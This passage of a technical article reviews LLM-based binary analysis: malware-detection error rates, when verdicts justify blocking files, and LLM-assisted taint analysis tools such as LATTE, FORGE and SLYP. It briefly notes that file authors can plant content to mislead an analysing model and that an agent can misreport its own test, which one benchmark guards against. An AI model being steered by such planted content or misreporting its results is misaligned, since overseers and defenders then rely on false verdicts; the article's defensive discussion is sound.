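| Project Ire, drivers | 8.3 | 1.7 | 200 | 4% |
| Project Ire, hard files | 2.6 | 7.4 | 400 | 0.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, BinaryAudit | 4.9 | 5.1 | 1,698 | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, Windows files in MARS | 9.7 | 0.3 | 34 | 22% |
| Ire's driver recall with a 0.001% false-positive rate | 8.3 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 99% |

The Qwen result looks much better than the others, but its false-positive rate comes from a single false alarm among 297 harmless files, so the true rate could easily be several times higher. The BinaryAudit row may slightly understate how often Gemini would alert a company to an infected file, because the benchmark counts a failure when a model flags the file but names the wrong function. The rates for hard files are probably too pessimistic for the 10,000 files, most of which would be easier to clear than the ones Microsoft's other tools could not classify.

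Microsoft doesn't need to run Ire on every file, because other tools can deal with the easy ones first. Suppose those tools clear 9,980 of the harmless files and pass on the other 10, along with all 10 malicious ones. Even with its rates for hard files, Ire would then raise about three alarms, and 87% of them would be correct. It would still miss seven of the malicious files.

This order also saves money. In BinaryAudit, Opus 4.6 took nearly an hour and cost about $5.70 on an average clean file, so checking 10,000 files that way would cost around $57,000.

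### When a verdict can block a file

A missed file can let an attacker steal data or encrypt a company's computers. The effect of a false alarm depends on what happens next. If an analyst reviews it, it takes up the analyst's time. At half an hour each, reviewing the 208 alarms in the driver example would take 104 hours, or about 12 hours for each malicious file found. A company might accept that for a one-off check of a sensitive system, but probably not every day.

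If the product blocks the file automatically, the cost falls on whoever needs it. Suppose a missed file costs *M* and a wrongly blocked one costs *B*. Blocking is then cheaper on average when the probability that the file is malicious is greater than

*B* / (*B* + *M*)

If missing a malicious file does 50 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one, the threshold for blocking is about a 2% chance that the file is malicious. That may be reasonable for an unknown attachment that nobody is waiting for. If the file is a driver that thousands of computers need to start, blocking it wrongly might do 50 times as much harm as a miss, and the threshold rises to 98%. Ire's precision on drivers was 98%, but it would be that high only where about half the files are malicious. Microsoft's Defender products scan more than a billion devices a month, and one mistaken block can repeat on every machine that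 has the file.

Microsoft calls a detection strong enough to justify automatic blocking a *conviction case*. Ire wrote one for malware from an advanced persistent threat, a well-resourced group that targets particular victims over a long period. According to Microsoft, no other reverse engineer at the company, human or machine, had done this for that sample before. Defender now blocks it. Microsoft gives no numerical standard for a conviction in its announcement, and it presents Ire's driver results as support for using the agent alongside expert reviewers.

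A verdict of "malicious" without supporting evidence, from any of the systems in the table, would be too weak to justify blocking an important file. The verdict would be stronger if the system identified the harmful code and showed that the program can reach it, in a way that a separate tool or a person could confirm. For the dnsmasq backdoor, the system would trace the command from the network packet to the shell. Blocking only the exact file would also limit the damage from a mistake, whereas a rule that matches similar files could block many harmless ones.

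Clearing a file calls for similar caution, because many of the hard files that Ire called benign were malicious. A file's author can also include content meant to mislead a model. If a model calls a file benign but another tool has flagged it, the file should go to an analyst instead of being released. The same applies when the analysis fails. In MARS, a fault in how the system collected evidence meant that eleven malicious files got no verdict from any of the six models. A product that treated a missing verdict as a clean result would have let all eleven run.

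## Model output as input to taint analysis and vulnerability search

A legitimate program can still contain a mistake that lets an attacker take control of it. In many of these mistakes, the program uses outside data somewhere dangerous without checking it. *Taint analysis* looks for such mistakes by marking outside data as tainted and following it through the program. A *source* is where the data enters, such as a function that reads from the network. A *sink* is where the data can do harm, such as a function that runs a command or copies text without checking its length. If the program checks or overwrites the data on the way, the analysis removes the mark.

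The analysis needs a list of sources and sinks, including which parameter of each function matters. For example, `recv` reads data from the network into the buffer given by its second parameter. Experts used to write these lists by hand, along with rules for what counts as a proper check. Some tools now leave both jobs to a language model, so one misread function can determine which parts of the program the analysis covers. There is still little research on this. Of the 246 papers on AI and binaries covered in *SoK*, seven are mainly about tracking data and 13 about finding unknown vulnerabilities, while 41 are about detecting malware.

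### How LATTE divides the work

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing the Power of LLM to Support Binary Taint Analysis*, introduced LATTE, the first such tool for binaries to use a language model. It combines Ghidra with GPT-4 in four steps:

1. GPT-4 decides whether each library function is a sink, and which of its parameters need checking.
2. Conventional program analysis finds every call to a sink and traces the relevant argument backwards through the functions that supplied it.
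3. GPT-4 labels the sources, and LATTE keeps only the paths on which data from a source can reach a sink.
4. GPT-4 reads the pseudocode along each path, one function at a time, and decides whether there is a flaw.

Accuracy depended heavily on how much code each prompt contained. It was 28.7 percentage points lower when GPT-4 received the whole program at once, and 46.4 points lower when GPT-4 received only the lines that handled tainted data.

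The main test used the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of small programs with planted flaws and matching safe versions. LATTE was only slightly more accurate than Emtaint, the best earlier tool. For command injection, where outside data ends up in a command that the program runs, LATTE's accuracy was 96.5% and Emtaint's was 92.7%. But LATTE covered two kinds of flaw that Emtaint didn't support.

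Liu and colleagues then ran four tools on 49 firmware images from routers and similar devices.

| Tool | Alerts | True | False | Distinct bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karonte | 74 | 46 | 28 | 37 |
| Arbiter | 300 | 151 | 149 | 52 |
| Emtaint | 1,583 | 1,518 | 65 | 98 |
| LATTE | 255 | 222 | 33 | 119 |

LATTE found the largest number of distinct bugs. Of these, 37 were previously unknown, and ten received CVE numbers. Only 4% of Emtaint's alerts were false, compared with 13% of LATTE's, and Emtaint was much faster, but it reported each bug about 15 times on average.

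"True" here means that outside data can reach a sink, which doesn't show that the flaw can be triggered. On Juliet, about 82% of the functions that GPT-4 labelled as sources or sinks really were, and the researchers used only the correct labels in the firmware test.

### Two mistakes followed through the tool

Suppose the payment program changes a customer's name with this function:

```c
void set_name(struct account *acc) {
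    char text[64];
    read_field(text, 64);        /* fills text from a network message */
    copy_text(acc->name, text);  /* copies text of any length */
}
```

The `name` field holds 16 bytes and the message can supply 64, so a long name overflows the field. Correct labels mark `read_field` as a source and `copy_text` as a sink whose second parameter needs checking. A tool like LATTE starts at the call to `copy_text`, traces `text` back to `read_field`, and gives the function to the model, which compares the sizes and reports an overflow.

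If the model doesn't label `copy_text` as a sink, the tool never looks for calls to it and never sends `set_name` to the model to judge. If 30 other functions call `copy_text`, the tool misses those paths too. It then returns an empty list of alerts, as it would for a safe program. A missing source label has a similar effect, because the tool traces `text` backwards, finds no known source and drops the path.

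In the Juliet tests, GPT-4 always labelled the source and sink that mattered. But these were mostly standard functions such as `recv` and `system`, and Liu and colleagues warn that models do worse on functions they haven't seen before. A model is therefore more likely to fail to label a function like `copy_text`, which was written for one program.

The analysis can also miss paths when all the labels are right. In some Juliet programs, Ghidra showed a call with two arguments instead of three, which broke the connection between source and sink. In the firmware, LATTE missed 16 bugs that Emtaint found, because it didn't detect that two pointers referred to the same memory.

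On Juliet, however, GPT-4's misjudgments caused more missed flaws than lost paths did. LATTE missed 1,234 vulnerable programs but failed to extract a path for only 201, and GPT-4 had the relevant code for most of the others. The great majority of the misjudged programs contained integer overflows, in which a calculation produces a number too large for its type. For the other three kinds of flaw, lost paths could explain up to half of the misses.

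A wrong detail in a model's output can hide a real flaw or produce a false report. For example, in the standard function `fscanf`, GPT-4 mistook the parameter that describes the input's format for the one that receives the input. The table shows what similar mistakes would do in the payment program.

| Mistake | Real flaw hidden | False report |
|---|---|---|
| The model swaps the parameters of `copy_text` | The tool traces `acc->name`, finds no outside data there and drops the path | Another function copies the fixed text "unknown" over an old message, and the tool reports it because the old message came from outside |
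| The size of `name` is wrong | The model takes it for 64 bytes, so every message seems to fit | A corrected version has 64 bytes, but the model still assumes 16 |

The model may catch a false report when it reads the code at the end, but it does not review paths that the tool has already dropped.

### The same programs as source code

Liu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the Juliet programs as source code. The table shows the percentage of programs it judged correctly.

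| Kind of flaw | Stripped binary | Source code |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 96.5 | 98.1 |
| Outside data used as a format string | 93.9 | 96.9 |
| Integer overflow | 62.1 | 80.0 |
| Loop limit taken from outside without a check | 73.3 | 78.4 |

The gap is by far the largest for integer overflow, and most of it seems to come from missing names. When the binaries kept their symbol tables, LATTE's accuracy on integer overflow was 78.9%, almost as high as with source code. Juliet's programs print their results with helper functions such as `printIntLine`, whose names reveal the type of a number. Real programs may not contain such hints, so stripping them might reduce accuracy less.

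Both tests used the same programs, but a different tool extracted the paths from the source code, and it may have lost fewer of them. GPT-4 is also an old model, and the strongest models in *Humans vs. Machines* scored about the same with pseudocode and source code, although that study measured general understanding.

### What newer systems report

In *VulBinLLM*, Hussain, Huang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite the pseudocode and add comments about possible weaknesses before judging it. On Juliet's command injection programs, VulBinLLM missed nothing but raised 191 false alarms, whereas LATTE missed 68 flaws and raised no false alarms. The comments may have contributed to the false alarms, since the model could have treated its own guesses as evidence. The comparison is rough because some of VulBinLLM's counts are inconsistent. For example, it lists 1,055 correct detections in a set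 with 960 vulnerable programs. Hussain and colleagues didn't test VulBinLLM on real software.

*Feedback-Driven Execution for LLM-Based Binary Analysis* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) presents FORGE, which splits the tracing of data among many agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent follows one piece of data through one function and hands the next function to a new agent. FORGE reported 1,274 vulnerabilities in 3,457 firmware binaries. Two people reviewed a random sample of 350 reports, and Zhang and colleagues used the results to estimate that 72.3% of all the reports are real.

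About 81% of the sampled command injection reports were real bugs, but only 59% of the buffer overflow reports were. This fits the payment example, because an overflow report, unlike a command injection report, depends on getting sizes right.

Dividing the work produced far more valid reports. On a sample of 500 binaries, FORGE made 172 reports, of which 136 held up, while a single agent with the same model made an average of 8.4, of which 1.3 held up. *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (2025) describes a similar system, FirmHive, which found 1,802 vulnerabilities with 71% precision.

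*Humans vs. Machines* briefly describes two other agents but does not give their false-positive rates. ClearAgent, presented in a workshop talk at ICFP/SPLASH (2025), gives a model tools for investigating possible vulnerabilities step by step. BINREX plans its analysis, writes its own IDA scripts and checks the results. Its developers tested it on 72 tasks and used it on malware in industry, so it is more general than a vulnerability finder.

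*Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) provides the strongest evidence. Its agent, SLYP, looks for flaws that occur when two requests to a Windows service change the same memory at the same time. Like classic taint analysis, this search depends on following data between functions. The test covered 379 functions, of which 64 were vulnerable.

| Agent and model | Vulnerable functions found | False reports | Share of reports that were false |
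|---|---|---|---|
| SLYP, GPT-5.4 | 64 | 2 | 3.0% |
| SLYP, Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 4 | 5.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 61 | 5 | 7.6% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 17 | 25.8% |

The last column, which Lee and colleagues call the false-positive rate, isn't comparable with the rates for malware detectors. As a share of the 315 safe functions, Claude Code's 17 false reports come to 5.4%.

These scores are somewhat inflated because they use the best of three runs for each component. The list of 64 flaws also consists of those the agents found plus some that other researchers had reported, so a flaw that everyone missed would not count against any agent.

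With SLYP's tools, Claude Code's result improved to 62 functions and four false reports. One of these tools resolves calls made through C++ function tables, which decompilers often lose. Many of Claude Code's original errors therefore came from missing information about the program rather than a limit of the model.

### Checking a finding

The most convincing check is to reproduce the flaw on the original binary. SLYP runs a test against the real service with a debugger attached, and accepts a finding only if the resulting crash can be traced to the reported code. This check would expose an invented flaw or a wrong buffer size. A crash in rewritten code would not be enough, because an LLM decompiler can add or remove flaws.

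An agent can also misreport its own test. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) uses a separate program, which the agent can't reach, to record every crash of the target system, whether or not the agent mentions it. *Bond* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses fuzzing to automatically check the results of taint analysis on firmware.

Failing to reproduce a flaw doesn't show that it isn't there. Of 40 cases based on confirmed vulnerabilities, SLYP produced a crash in 27 with Claude Opus 4.6, 23 with GPT-5.4 and only five with the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, although Haiku had found 42 of the 64 vulnerable functions. Stronger models will probably reproduce more, but a tool that discarded every unconfirmed report would still miss real flaws. Some flaws also never cause a crash, such as a command injection that runs the wrong command.

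Tying each claim to an address takes less work. FORGE records where in the binary each step of a path takes place, and a second round of agents checks the steps at those addresses. This can catch a call that doesn't exist or data that never reaches the sink, but not an error in the disassembler's output, because both rounds rely on the same tool. The conclusion may also be wrong even when every step is real, for example if an earlier function has already rejected long names. More than a quarter of FORGE's reports were false even though they came with addresses.

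An analyst can catch that kind of mistake by considering who controls the data and what the callers have already checked. Addresses make the review faster, but at half an hour each, FORGE's 1,274 reports would still take 637 hours, including about 176 hours on false ones. People can also accept a plausible but false explanation, as the participants in *Decompiling the Synergy* did when they reported overflows that a model had invented.

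All three checks start from a report, so none of them can recover a path that the tool dropped. A second tool with different weaknesses can help. LATTE and Emtaint together found 135 distinct bugs in the 49 firmware images, 16 more than LATTE alone. *FirmAgent* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses fuzzing to observe where outside data enters the running firmware, then has a model trace the paths from there. The model doesn't have to recognise each source by name, but this method can miss sources that the fuzzer never reaches.

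A tool could also list every function that the model labelled harmless, so that an analyst could notice `copy_text` among them. Reading the list would take a few minutes for a Juliet program, which needs 48 queries to label its library functions. The standard C library on Linux needs 3,000 to 4,000 queries, but an analyst could reuse the checked list for every program that uses the library. Each program's own functions would still need a separate review.
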